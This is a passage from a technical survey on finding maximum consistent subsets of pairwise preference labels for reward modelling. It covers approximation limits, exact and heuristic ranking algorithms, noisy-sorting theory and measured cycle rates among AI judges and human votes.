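Modak (2026), in *A 2-Approximation for Directed Feedback Vertex Set*, notes that O(log n log log n) is still the best known factor for general graphs. Modak achieves a factor of 2 if any two responses that beat the same response, or lost to the same response, have also been compared with each other. The guaranteed running time is of order n^18, or about 10^18 steps for ten responses. The factor of 2 is guaranteed for deleting responses but doesn't carry over to deleting labels, because turning labels into nodes usually destroys the structure the algorithm needs.

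### Why the one-half limit and the deletion algorithm don't conflict

Suppose 1,000 responses have 10,000 labels, and deleting 10 labels would remove every cycle. With natural logarithms, log n log log n is about 13.4. If the hidden constant is 1, the algorithm deletes at most 134 labels and keeps 98.7 percent. This seems to contradict a limit of one half.

The results are consistent because the one-half theorem concerns a fixed share of bad labels and a growing number of responses. The algorithm's factor grows with the number of responses, so its guarantee eventually becomes weaker than that of taking an order or its reverse, whichever keeps more labels. The table shows the guaranteed share of labels kept if we run both methods and use the better result, again assuming a hidden constant of 1.

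| Labels that must go | 100 responses | 1,000 responses | 1 million responses | Responses at which the guarantee falls to one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 96.4% | about 3 × 10^46 |
| 1% | 93.0% | 86.7% | 63.7% | about 39 million |
| 5% | 64.8% | 50% | 50% | about 310 |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% | about 43 |

These numbers apply to a single connected comparison graph. A dataset with millions of responses usually splits by prompt into many small graphs, each with a much smaller n.

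When even the best order violates many labels, Charikar, Makarychev and Makarychev's algorithm for maximum acyclic subgraph guarantees an order that satisfies slightly more than half of all labels. If the best order for n responses satisfies a share 1/2 + δ of the labels, the algorithm finds one that satisfies at least 1/2 plus an amount of order δ/log n. If the constant factor is 1 and the best order satisfies 90 percent of the labels, the guarantee is about 56 percent for 1,000 responses and 53 percent for a million. This gain over one half also approaches zero as the number of responses grows.

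### When each response has few comparisons

If no response appears in more than d labels, an algorithm by Berger and Shor has a ratio of at least 1/2 plus an amount of order 1/√d. For a fixed d, this gain over 1/2 doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

The algorithm first sets aside pairs of opposite labels, since all orders do equally well on them. It then goes through the responses in random order. For each response, it counts the wins and losses among the remaining labels, keeps the larger group, deletes the other, and removes the response from further consideration.

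The kept labels can't form a cycle. Every response in a cycle has both a win and a loss within it, but the algorithm kept only wins or only losses between the first response it reached and the others in the cycle. In the four-response example, if the algorithm starts with C, it keeps C's two wins and deletes C's loss to B. The other three labels contain no cycle, and the algorithm keeps them all if it takes A next.

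Keeping the larger group guarantees at least half the labels. The extra gain comes from the random order. Even if a response starts with equal numbers of wins and losses, some of its opponents are gone by the time the algorithm reaches it, so its remaining wins and losses differ by chance, by an amount of order √d. If every response starts with d/2 wins and d/2 losses, a normal approximation puts the expected share of kept labels at about 1/2 + 0.31/√d, which is 57 percent for d = 20 and 53 percent for d = 100.

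Limiting each node to d edges improves the best ratio for MAX CUT by only about 1/d, ignoring logarithmic factors. Buhai and colleagues point out that a gain of order 1/√d is possible for problems such as 3SAT, where no efficient algorithm can beat a random assignment on general inputs. Ranking behaves like those problems, so sparse data improve its ratio more than they improve MAX CUT's, though its ratio on general inputs is lower.

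Much better ratios are possible for very small d. Newman's algorithm guarantees a ratio of 8/9 when each response appears in at most three labels, although finding the exact maximum is still NP-hard in that case. Guruswami and colleagues note that efficient algorithms can find the exact maximum if the comparison graph can be drawn without any arrows crossing.

### Comparison with MAX-2SAT

| | MAX-2SAT | Ranking responses |
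|---|---|---|
| All constraints can hold | easy to satisfy all | easy to satisfy all |
| Best ratio that holds for every input size | 0.940 | 1/2 |
| A small share ε must be broken | can satisfy 1 − C√ε, whatever the size | can't guarantee noticeably more than 1/2 for every size |
| Best known factor for the number of deletions | order √log n | order log n log log n |
| Constant factor for the number of deletions | NP-hard | NP-hard |

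Ranking and MAX-2SAT differ most when the data is nearly consistent. As the share of bad clauses approaches zero, an efficient algorithm for MAX-2SAT can satisfy a share of the clauses that approaches 100 percent, however many variables there are. For rankings, the guarantee that holds for any number of responses is half of the labels, unless no labels are bad, in which case it is all of them. In this respect, ranking resembles unique games more than it resembles MAX-2SAT.

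If 99 percent of preference labels are consistent, anyone who applied the MAX-2SAT ratio would therefore expect to keep 93 percent of the labels, which is too optimistic for the worst case.

Hardness results about the number of deletions don't show this difference, because approximating the minimum within a constant factor is NP-hard for both problems. For MAX-2SAT, unnecessary deletions can be numerous compared with the minimum but are still a small share of the data when ε is small, whereas for rankings they can be almost half the data.

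## Real comparison data: small groups, dense tournaments and exact solutions

The worst-case limits on ordering responses apply to a single connected comparison graph that can grow without bound. Preference datasets grow mostly by adding prompts, and each new prompt starts a separate graph, usually with two to nine responses. Many of these graphs can't contain a cycle, and for graphs this small a simple exact algorithm finds the largest consistent subset of comparisons in at most a few thousand steps.

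### One pair per prompt

The simplest datasets have two responses per prompt and one label for each pair. The comparison graph is then a collection of isolated arrows. It has no cycles, so removing cycles requires no deletions, even if many of the labels are wrong.

If several annotators label the same pair, a majority vote gives the maximum consistent subset. The MultiPref dataset, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, has 5,323 prompts, 10,461 distinct responses and four annotations per comparison. If three annotators prefer A and one prefers B, the best solution deletes the dissenting label. If they split two against two, it deletes both labels on one side, and the data don't determine which side. One of the datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also has three to five annotators per pair, but the paper trains on the share of annotators who prefer each response,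 so it doesn't have to delete any labels.

Votes from Chatbot Arena also belong here when developers use them to train a reward model. On this website, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous language models and votes for one. Each prompt produces two new answers, so the votes rarely share a response.

### Several responses per prompt

For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 labels. For two datasets from 2023, GPT-4 scored four responses per prompt (UltraFeedback) and ranked seven (Nectar). Labels from a single ranking or a single list of scores can't form a cycle.

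The same is true of most labels in a much newer dataset. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million labels on 300,000 questions, mostly from Reddit and Stack Exchange. In the labels from these sites, a comment is preferred to an earlier one if it has the higher vote score, so every arrow runs from a higher score to a lower one. The voters may have disagreed a great deal, but adding up their votes removed the contradictions before the labels were created.

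Cycles can appear when someone judges each pair separately. In *TaP* (2025), at least five AI models compare every pair of the selected responses to a prompt. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of *Voting with the Graph*, uses similar comparisons during reinforcement learning. An AI judge compares every pair of the language model's several responses to a prompt, and the method breaks any cycles before it computes rewards.

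When a pair has several labels, we can first cancel opposite ones, as Berger and Shor's algorithm does. If three models prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, one arrow from A to B remains. Each pair then has at most one arrow, weighted by the majority's margin.

### The exact algorithm for a small group

We can find the best order without trying all of them. For any set S of responses, let f(S) be the smallest number of labels within S that an order of S can violate. Some response r must come last in S. Ranking r last violates exactly the labels in which r beats another member of S, and the rest of S can then take its own best order. Therefore

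f(S) = the minimum over r in S of [f(S without r) + number of labels in which r beats another member of S].

The algorithm starts with single responses, where f is zero, and works up to the full set. This method, dynamic programming over subsets, saves time because the best order of a set doesn't depend on what comes after it, so the algorithm solves each subset only once.

The labels in the four-response example are A over B, B over C, C over A, A over D, C over D and D over B. The value of f is zero for every pair. It is 1 for {A, B, C} and {B, C, D}, whose labels form cycles, and zero for the other two triples. The last step compares four choices.

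| Response in last place | Labels it wins | Fewest violations among the other three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 |

It is best to put B last. The stored best order for the other three is C, A, D, so the full order is C, A, D, B, with one deletion. For weighted arrows, the algorithm adds up weights instead of counting labels.

A group of n responses has 2^n subsets, and the algorithm considers n × 2^(n−1) choices in total.

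| Responses | Orders | Subsets | Choices to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 32 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 512 | 2,304 |
| 16 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 65,536 | 524,288 |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10^32 | 1.1 billion | 16 billion |

Finding the exact solution for a dataset with 100,000 prompts and nine responses to each requires evaluating about 230 million choices, which takes an ordinary computer a few seconds at most. Doubling the number of prompts doubles the time. NP-hardness would matter only if the number of responses per prompt kept growing.

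Liu and colleagues recommend exhaustive search for up to ten responses and a fast heuristic by Eades, Lin and Smyth for larger groups. The heuristic puts a response first if it has no losses and last if it has no wins. Otherwise, it puts the response with the largest surplus of wins over losses first, then continues with the rest. It runs in under a millisecond for up to eight responses, but it can miss the best order. In the four-response example, A and C both have a surplus of one. Starting with C leads to the best order, but starting with A can lead to A, B, C, D, which violates two labels. Dynamic programming needs only 1,024 choices for eight responses, so there is little reason to accept this risk in small groups.

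### Leaderboards

A leaderboard ranks language models, so its graph has one node per model and pools votes from many prompts. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models. About a third of the possible pairs (2,650 of 8,256) have at least 50 votes that aren't ties.

This graph is far too large for a table of all subsets, which would need 2^129 entries, or about 7 × 10^38. But we can often split the graph into strongly connected components, groups of nodes that can all reach one another along the arrows. We can find these components quickly, and every cycle lies within one of them, so we can order each one separately. For example, if all the strong models beat all the weak ones, no cycle contains both a strong and a weak model.

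A component may still be large. If it is a tournament, with an arrow for every pair, finding the best order exactly is NP-hard, but approximating it is much easier than for graphs with missing pairs.

### KwikSort

KwikSort, by Ailon, Charikar and Newman, orders a tournament much as quicksort sorts numbers. It picks a random response as the pivot, puts the responses that beat it above and those it beats below, then repeats this within each part. In the four-response example, picking A or D first leads to the best order, which violates one label, and picking B or C first leads to two violations, so the average is 1.5.

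On average, KwikSort violates at most three times as many labels as the best possible ranking does. It violates a label "u over v" only when the pivot p beats u and v beats p, so that v ends up above u. The three responses then form a cycle. Each violation therefore belongs to one cyclic triple whose members were still together when the algorithm picked one of them as the pivot. If this happens to cyclic triple t with probability q(t), the expected number of violations is the sum of q(t) over all cyclic triples.

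Each of the triple's three responses is equally likely to be the pivot, so each of its three labels is the violated one with probability q(t)/3. KwikSort can violate a given label only once, so the values of q(t)/3 over all cyclic triples containing that label add up to at most 1, and the values of q(t) add up to at most 3. Any valid set of deletions includes a label from every cyclic triple, so the sum of q(t) over all cyclic triples is at most three times the number of deletions in any valid set, including the smallest.

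The proof requires a label for every pair. If some pairs have not been compared, KwikSort may lack the label it needs to place a response on one side of a pivot. For general graphs, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any constant approximation factor.

### Getting arbitrarily close to the minimum

In 2007, Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy found a polynomial-time approximation scheme for tournaments. For any fixed ε > 0, it finds an order that violates at most (1 + ε) times the minimum number of labels.

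The algorithm starts with an order that is within a constant factor of the best and improves it by moving single responses. If the improved order still violates a substantial share of the labels, an older method based on random sampling can find an order that violates at most a small fraction of n² more labels than necessary. This error is small compared with the minimum, because the minimum is a substantial share of n². If the improved order violates few labels, almost every response is already close to its correct place. The algorithm then cuts the order at a random point near the middle and treats each part separately.

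The running time grows steeply as ε shrinks, so the scheme is mainly of theoretical interest, but it shows that the one-half limit for general graphs doesn't apply to tournaments. The best order always keeps at least half the labels, so an order with nearly the minimum number of violations also keeps nearly the maximum number of labels.

*Tournament Ranking* (Song, Yang and Zang, 2026) gives exact polynomial-time algorithms for a special class of tournaments. If a graph contains five cycles that share no labels, at least five deletions are necessary. In this class, the largest number of such cycles always equals the smallest number of deletions, and a corresponding equality holds for any whole-number weights. The four-response example satisfies the equality with unweighted labels. Its two cyclic triples share the label B over C, so only one of them can be counted, and deleting that label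 breaks both. The algorithms find both the deletions and the cycles, and the cycles prove that no smaller set of deletions exists.

### Exact solutions for larger graphs

If a tournament needs only k deletions, each response's number of wins is a good guide to its place in the order. If no label violated the order of n responses, the response in place p would win n − p labels. Each violated label changes two win counts by one, so the win counts differ from these values by at most 2k in total.

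Uriel Feige's algorithm in *Faster FAST(Feedback Arc Set in Tournaments)* (2009) uses this kind of information to work out which responses could occupy each place in the best order, then runs dynamic programming over only those candidates. The running time is a power of n times 2^O(√k). The square root arises because m responses can be candidates for the same few places only if their win counts are off by a total of order m², so m is at most of order √k. With k = 100 and a hidden constant of 1, the exponential factor is about a thousand, even with hundreds of responses. The argument that the exponent couldn't be much smaller assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the 3SAT algorithms of October 2026 disproved.

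Integer programming doesn't require a label for every pair. It uses the same variables as the MaxSAT encoding, with p(AB) equal to 1 if A ranks above B and 0 otherwise, and replaces the two clauses for each triple with

0 ≤ p(AB) + p(BC) − p(AC) ≤ 1.

The solver first allows fractional values, which gives a lower bound on the number of deletions. If all the values in the solution are whole numbers, it is optimal. Otherwise the solver adds inequalities or tries both values of a variable. The 129 models on Chatbot Arena would need 8,256 variables and 699,008 inequalities, so solvers usually start with few inequalities and add others only when a solution violates them.

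Economists have long faced the same problem when they order the sectors of an economy so that goods flow mostly in one direction. Grötschel, Jünger and Reinelt reported in 1984 that their program had solved every input-output table available to them, with up to 60 sectors. Computers and solvers have improved greatly since then, but the difficulty depends heavily on how contradictory the data are, so we can't predict how long a solver will take from the number of nodes alone. Cussens's MaxSAT search also reached 60 nodes, but it couldn't prove that its answers were optimal.

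### Contradictions among human judgments

People often disagree about which of two responses is better. The InstructGPT paper reported that its training labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. People also sometimes contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, a sample small enough that the true figure could plausibly lie between about 57 and 79 percent. "Slightly better" judgments were so unreliable that the paper tested its models only on "much better" ones.

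These figures don't measure how common cycles are. A majority vote resolves a disagreement about one pair, and datasets with only one pair per prompt can't have cycles. Leaderboards provide some indirect evidence about cycles in human preferences, because they use human votes to compare many models.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, used 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models to compute the log-odds of winning for each pair. Xing then split these log-odds into a part that differences between scores can explain and a remaining, cyclic part. The cyclic part made up 4.2 percent of the total sum of squares. Random variation in the votes would produce a cyclic share of 2.5 percent on average, and one as large as 4.2 percent in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

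A cyclic part in this sense doesn't require a cycle in the comparison graph. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 60 percent of votes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two results imply that A beats C in 69 percent of votes, so no scores fit all three results exactly. But the order A, B, C agrees with every majority, so we don't need to delete any of the results.

Bakshi and colleagues found a systematic pattern of this kind. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of the decisive votes between them, although their results against other models implied only 60.3 percent. When voters compared two versions of the same model, the log-odds of the preferred version winning were 1.37 times what the scores predicted. One explanation is that similar models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. Correcting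 for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The Bradley-Terry model therefore misjudges the size of some preferences, but their direction remains mostly consistent.

### Cycles among AI judges

Researchers have measured cycles within single prompts mainly for AI judges, because these can compare every pair at little expense. Liu and colleagues used RewardBench 2, a test set with one good and three worse responses per prompt. In the first version of their paper, judges produced a cycle on up to 6.7 percent of prompts. The later version uses newer judges and reports rates from 5.0 percent for GPT-5.2 to 8.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Tossing a coin for each of the six pairs would produce a cycle 62.5 percent of the time, because only 24 of the 64 possible outcomes are consistent with a ranking.

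The judge's instructions also affect the rate. When Liu and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to declare a tie whenever it was in doubt, the rate was 2.3 percent, compared with 6.7 percent when they told it to look for a clear winner. A tie adds no arrow to the graph, so it can't contribute to a cycle. But the share of correct choices was also lower with the tie instruction, at 77 percent instead of 86 percent.

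With four responses and at most one arrow per pair, deleting one label is always enough to remove every cycle. If one response wins or loses all its comparisons, only the other three can form a cycle. Otherwise, if there are no ties, the graph must have the same structure as the four-response example. A tie only removes an arrow, so it can't increase the number of deletions needed. At a cycle rate of 8.2 percent, cleaning therefore removes about 1.4 percent of the labels if there are no ties.

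Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four AI models compare eight summaries of each of 30 news documents. When the models judged coherence, between 0.8 and 4.1 percent of triples were cyclic. Eight summaries contain 56 triples, so even at these rates, between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. For fluency, one model produced cycles on two thirds of the documents. On the worst document for coherence, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic, more than the average of 14 expected if coin tosses decided the comparisons. Gupta and Kumar used integer programming to find the exact minimum deletions for these graphs.

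Cycles are more common when the responses are similar in quality. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from three language models at a time. Its judgments contradicted each other on 4.0 percent of prompts when the three models clearly differed in strength and on 8.5 percent when they were closely matched. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, the rate was 21 to 23 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from coin tosses. Xu and colleagues found no cycle among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all the prompts.

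*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tests a much larger group, with 80 responses. A model called JEV compared every pair, and 639 of the 82,160 triples were cyclic. Swapping the order of the two options changed JEV's choice for 37 percent of the pairs where it had been least confident and for none where it had been more than 95 percent confident. The least confident fifth of the pairs produced about five sixths of the changes.

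| Judge | Group | Measure | Observed | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several models (Liu and colleagues) | 4 responses | prompts with a cycle | 5.0–8.2% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Xu and colleagues) | 3 responses | prompts with a cycle | 4.0–8.5% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (Xu and colleagues) | 3 responses | prompts with a cycle | 21–23% | 25% |
| Four models (Gupta and Kumar) | 8 summaries | cyclic triples, coherence | 0.8–4.1% | 25% |
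| Four models (Gupta and Kumar) | 8 summaries | documents with a cycle | 33–67% | over 99.9% |
| JEV (*JEV versus LLMs*) | 80 responses | cyclic triples | 0.8% | 25% |

Other studies report rates from 2 percent, for GPT-4o on Nectar in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), to 15.3 percent, for Gemini 2.5 in Jahan and colleagues' work. These rates are hard to compare because some studies count triples, while others take chains in which A beats B and B beats C, and check whether A also beats C. A cyclic triple contains three such chains and a consistent triple only one, so the rate per chain can be up to three times the rate per triple.

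The number of cycles also says little about the number of deletions. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula from the 1940s that counts the cyclic triples in a tournament from the number of wins w of each response:

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all responses.

The first term counts all triples, and the second counts the consistent ones, because each consistent triple has exactly one response that beats the other two. In the four-response example, the responses have 2, 1, 2 and 1 wins, which gives 4 − 2 = 2 cyclic triples. Two is the maximum for four responses, so the standard coefficient of consistency, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0. Even so, deleting one of the six labels is enough to make the rest consistent.

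### Where hard instances could still arise

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the curation of millions of preference pairs, reports that cycles typically arise in clusters of inconsistent labels over similar prompts and responses. Treating near-identical responses as a single node could join many isolated arrows into a large, sparse graph with only a few labels per node. The guarantees for tournaments wouldn't apply to such a graph.

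Leaderboards with missing pairs can also be hard to clean, even if most pairs have votes. For example, we can add 100 nodes to a hard, sparse graph of 100 nodes, so that the new nodes lose to all the old ones and have a consistent ranking among themselves. At least three quarters of all pairs then have a label, but none of the new labels is in a cycle, so the minimum number of deletions is the same as before and just as hard to approximate. However, the deleted labels are a smaller share of the data, so a poor solution does less damage.

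Pooling consistent rankings can produce any comparison graph. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that cycles in a language model's choices can come from switching between several coherent preferences. In David McGarvey's 1953 construction, we make A beat B by two votes, without affecting any other pair, by adding one ranking that starts with A, B and continues with the other responses, and another that lists the others in reverse and ends with A, B. Repeating this for every arrow produces the graph we want. Finding the best order for pooled rankings is therefore NP-hard, and Dwork, Kumar, Naor and Sivakumar showed in 2001 that this is true even with four rankings. But the problem only becomes hard with many responses. Even when *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* deliberately built cycles from UltraFeedback, it produced a few hundred small cycles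 per dataset, each of which a computer can solve immediately.

Large groups of almost equally good responses may also produce hard instances. If a judge's choices are close to coin tosses, the minimum number of deletions k is a large share of all the labels, so √k grows in proportion to the number of responses and Feige's algorithm loses its advantage. The exact optimum is also less useful in this case, because in a large tournament of pure coin tosses the best order keeps only slightly more labels than a random order, which keeps about half.

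## When wrong labels are random

The one-half limit for rankings applies when contradictions in the comparison graph fall in the worst possible places. Suppose instead that the responses to a prompt have a true order, and that each label is independently wrong with the same probability p < 1/2, called the flip rate. The order that satisfies the most labels is then the most likely one. If every pair has a label and there are many responses, this order is also close to the true one, and a polynomial-time algorithm can almost always find it.

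### The most likely order

If an order that satisfies s of m labels is the true one, then s labels are right and m − s are wrong. The probability of the recorded labels is therefore

(1 − p)^s × p^(m − s) = p^m × ((1 − p)/p)^s.

Since p is below one half, (1 − p)/p is above 1, so the probability rises with s. The order that makes the labels most probable is therefore the one that satisfies the most labels, and those labels form a maximum consistent subset. The argument also holds when some pairs have no label or several, as long as the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the true order.

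The Marquis de Condorcet had this idea in the eighteenth century, for voters who sometimes misjudge which option is better. According to *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*, his method for breaking cycles gives consistent results only for three options. Young showed in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988) that applying the idea correctly means minimizing the total number of disagreements with the voters, a method known as Kemeny's rule.

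The most likely order can still be improbable. In the earlier example with four responses and six labels, a flip rate of 25 percent makes an order three times as likely for each additional label it satisfies. If all 24 orders were equally likely beforehand, the best order (C, A, D, B) has a 23 percent chance of being correct, and the six next most likely orders have a 7.7 percent chance each. The label that cleaning deletes, B over C, has only a 61 percent chance of being wrong.

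The most likely order also doesn't always start with the response most likely to be the best. Suppose eleven annotators compare every pair among A, B and C. They prefer A to B by 6 to 5, A to C by 6 to 5, and B to C by 11 to 0. The order A, B, C satisfies 23 of the 33 labels, more than any other. But if the flip rate is 45 percent, B has a 54 percent chance of being the best response and A has a 40 percent chance, because the next two most likely orders both start with B. Young points out that Borda's rule, which here amounts to counting wins, sometimes gives a sharper estimate of the best option. In this example it puts B first, with 16 wins to A's 12.

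### A flip rate of 25 percent

Suppose there are 100 responses, one label for each of the 4,950 pairs, and a flip rate of 25 percent. Two independent labels for the same pair would agree 62.5 percent of the time, less often than InstructGPT's labelers did. The true order satisfies about 3,712 labels, or 75 percent, and random variation rarely moves this share by more than 1.2 percentage points. The worst-case guarantee is 2,475 labels, or half.

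The best order satisfies slightly more labels than the true order. If the label between two neighbors in the true order is wrong, swapping them satisfies one more label and affects no others. The 100 responses form 50 separate pairs of neighbors, and about a quarter of their labels are wrong, so the best order gains at least 12 labels on average. The true order can be the best one only if all 99 labels between neighbors are right, and the probability of that is about 4 in 10 trillion. No method can recover the true order exactly, because a single unreliable label is the only direct evidence about which of two neighbors is better.

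Even ranking the responses by their number of wins does much better than the worst-case guarantee. Two responses that are 12 places apart differ by 6 wins on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. Under a normal approximation, this ranking satisfies about 72 percent of the labels and puts about 420 of the 4,950 pairs in the wrong order.

*Inference of rankings planted in random tournaments* (Kunisky, Spielman and Yu, 2024) proves that this simple method is nearly optimal for large tournaments, even when the flip rate p is close to one half. Let λ = 1/2 − p, and let n be the number of responses. If λ is much larger than 1/√n, the share of pairs that the method puts in the wrong order approaches zero, and its surplus of satisfied over violated labels approaches the best possible surplus. If λ is much smaller than 1/√n, no method does noticeably better than a random order. For 10,000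 responses, 1/√n is 1 percent, so ranking becomes difficult at a flip rate of around 49 percent.

### Why the best order is close to the true one

*Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that finds the best order with high probability when every pair has one label. The algorithm relies on a proof that the best order can't be far from the true one.

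If an order disagrees with the true order on D pairs, it satisfies at least as many labels as the true order only when at least half of the labels on those pairs are wrong. The probability of this is at most e^(−2λ²D), which is e^(−D/8) at a flip rate of 25 percent. For D = 80, this bound is about 1 in 22,000.

One such order is therefore unlikely to win, but there are many orders, and one of them might win by luck. The proof has to show that there aren't enough of them. Mao, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting*, show that at most e^n(1 + k)^n orders disagree with the true one on at most kn pairs. Multiplying this number by the probability e^(−kn/8) gives

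e^(n(1 + log(1 + k) − k/8)).

The exponent is negative once k reaches 38, so with many responses, the best order almost certainly disagrees with the true order on fewer than 38n pairs. That is less than 1 percent of all pairs for 10,000 responses, but for 100 responses it is 3,800 of 4,950 pairs, which makes the bound almost useless.

The algorithm also relies on no single response being far from its true place in the best order. Suppose the best order puts a response m places too low. Moving it back up can't make the order agree with more labels, so about half of the labels comparing it with the responses it would pass must be wrong. At a flip rate of 25 percent and m = 200, the probability of that many wrong labels is about 1 in 70 billion. With 1,000 responses, there are fewer than a million combinations of a response and a wrong place, so an error this large almost never happens.

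The exception is when many of the responses in between have also moved a long way. A move of length m then requires a number of other long moves proportional to m, for a total displacement of order m². But the total displacement within any long enough stretch of the order is at most proportional to the length of the stretch, by the same argument as for the whole order. The largest displacement is therefore of order log n.

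### Finding the best order

If we have an order in which every response is within k places of its position in the best order, we can find the best order by local dynamic programming. The algorithm repeatedly divides the places in half. Only the responses within k places of either end of a block could belong inside or outside it. There are at most 4k of these, so at most 2^(4k) sets of responses could fill the block.

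The algorithm stores the best order for each of these sets, starting with the shortest blocks. For a longer block, it tries every way to divide a set between the left and right halves, looks up the best order of each half, and counts the violated labels between them. There are at most 2^(2k) divisions. This algorithm considers only about n × 2^(4k) subsets, while the dynamic program for small groups considers all 2^n.

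To obtain a nearly correct order in the first place, Braverman and Mossel add the responses one at a time, in random order:

1. Start with the best order of the responses added so far, and cut it into blocks whose length is a large multiple of log n.
2. Compare the new response with every member of each block, and take a majority vote per block. The votes show where the response belongs to within about two blocks.
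3. Insert it there. Every response is now within order log n places of its position in the new best order.
4. Run the local dynamic program to find that order, then add the next response.

Since k is proportional to log n, 2^(6k) is a fixed power of n, so the running time is polynomial, but the exponent is enormous. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) derives an exponent of roughly 110,525/(1 − 2p)^4 from the proof, which is about 1.8 million at a flip rate of 25 percent.

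Geissmann and colleagues' algorithm, RiffleSort, takes time proportional to n log n for any fixed flip rate below 25 percent. It repeatedly inserts a batch of new responses by a noise-tolerant binary search and then repairs the order locally. The largest displacement in the resulting order is proportional to log n, and the total displacement is proportional to n. They prove that no algorithm can improve on either by more than a constant factor, though the result is not necessarily the best order.

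KwikSort, the quicksort-like method for tournaments, does much worse on random errors. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026) explains that one wrong comparison with a pivot misorders as many pairs as there are places between the response and the pivot. With n responses and a small flip rate p, quicksort misorders about n²p pairs, twice the number of wrong labels in the whole tournament. For 1,000 responses and a flip rate of 1 percent, that is about 10,000 pairs. Quicksort uses only about 11,000 of the 499,500 labels, so the others can't correct its mistakes.

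### How many labels each response needs

Braverman and Mossel's guarantee requires n − 1 labels per response if someone else chose the pairs. If the algorithm can choose the pairs, on the order of log n labels per response are enough.

Mao and colleagues study labels on N randomly chosen pairs and prove that the best possible method misorders on the order of n³/(Nλ²) pairs. If each response has d labels on average, then N = nd/2, and the share of misordered pairs is of order 1/(dλ²), which doesn't shrink as n grows with d fixed. Doubling the number of labels halves the error. At a flip rate of 25 percent, 1/λ² is 16, so if the hidden constant is 1, each response needs many more than 16 labels to make that share small.

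They also give a fast algorithm that comes within logarithmic factors of this limit when each response has at least order log n labels. It first counts each response's wins. If two responses have very different counts, it treats their order as settled and replaces the label between them with its expected value, 1/2 + λ for the stronger response. It then recounts with fresh labels. Each round removes some of the noise from the counts, so the next round can settle closer pairs. In simulations with a flip rate of 25 percent and labels on a tenth of all pairs, the number of misordered pairs grew almost in proportion to n as n rose from 1,000 to 10,000 responses. With 10,000 responses, each had about 1,000 labels.

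Preference datasets with a few responses per prompt are far from meeting these conditions. With three responses, one label per pair and a flip rate of 25 percent, at least one label is wrong 58 percent of the time, but the labels form a cycle only 19 percent of the time. In the other 39 percent of cases, the labels are consistent with a wrong order.

Even when three labels form a cycle, deleting one of them is more likely to remove a correct label than a wrong one. If p is the flip rate, the cycle contains one wrong label with probability 1 − p and two with probability p, or 1 + p on average. Nothing in the cycle distinguishes the three labels, so each is wrong with probability (1 + p)/3. That is 42 percent at a flip rate of 25 percent, and it is below one half whenever the flip rate is. The deletion in the four-response example was more likely to be right because the other labels provided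 additional evidence.

The choice of pairs matters as well as their number. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies labels on a fixed set of pairs instead of a random one. As an extreme case, suppose annotators compare every pair within each of two groups but only one pair across them. If every item in one group is better than every item in the other, that single label determines which group ranks higher. At a flip rate of 25 percent, the most likely order ranks the two groups wrongly a quarter of the time, however large they are.

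### Random mistakes on pairs that an adversary chooses

Makarychev, Makarychev and Vijayaraghavan (2013), in *Sorting Noisy Data with Partial Information*, combine random errors with an adversary's choices. The adversary first chooses any comparison graph without cycles. Each label then flips independently with the same probability, which can be any constant below one half. Finally, the adversary may restore some flipped labels and add labels that agree with the true order. Restoring labels can mislead an algorithm that expects purely random errors, even though it corrects some of them.

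For any fixed δ > 0, their algorithm violates at most (1 + δ) times the minimum possible number of labels, plus n times a power of log n. It first solves a vector relaxation in which labels can be partly violated. It then deletes the labels that the relaxed solution violates almost completely. Their number is at most slightly above the minimum number of deletions needed. Finally, it runs Seymour's algorithm on the remaining labels.

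Seymour's algorithm may delete log n log log n times as many labels as necessary, but by then few deletions are necessary. In worst-case graphs, a relaxed solution can hide contradictions by violating many labels slightly. This almost never happens with random flips, because there are far fewer essentially different relaxed solutions than ways to choose the flipped labels, and each solution is so unlikely to hide many flipped labels that probably none does.

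The additional term makes this a theoretical result. It includes a factor of (log n)^5, which is about 16,000 for 1,000 responses with natural logarithms. If the hidden constant is 1, the guarantee allows more deletions than there are labels. It is useful only if the number of wrong labels per response is much larger than (log n)^5.

### Close pairs and unequal annotators

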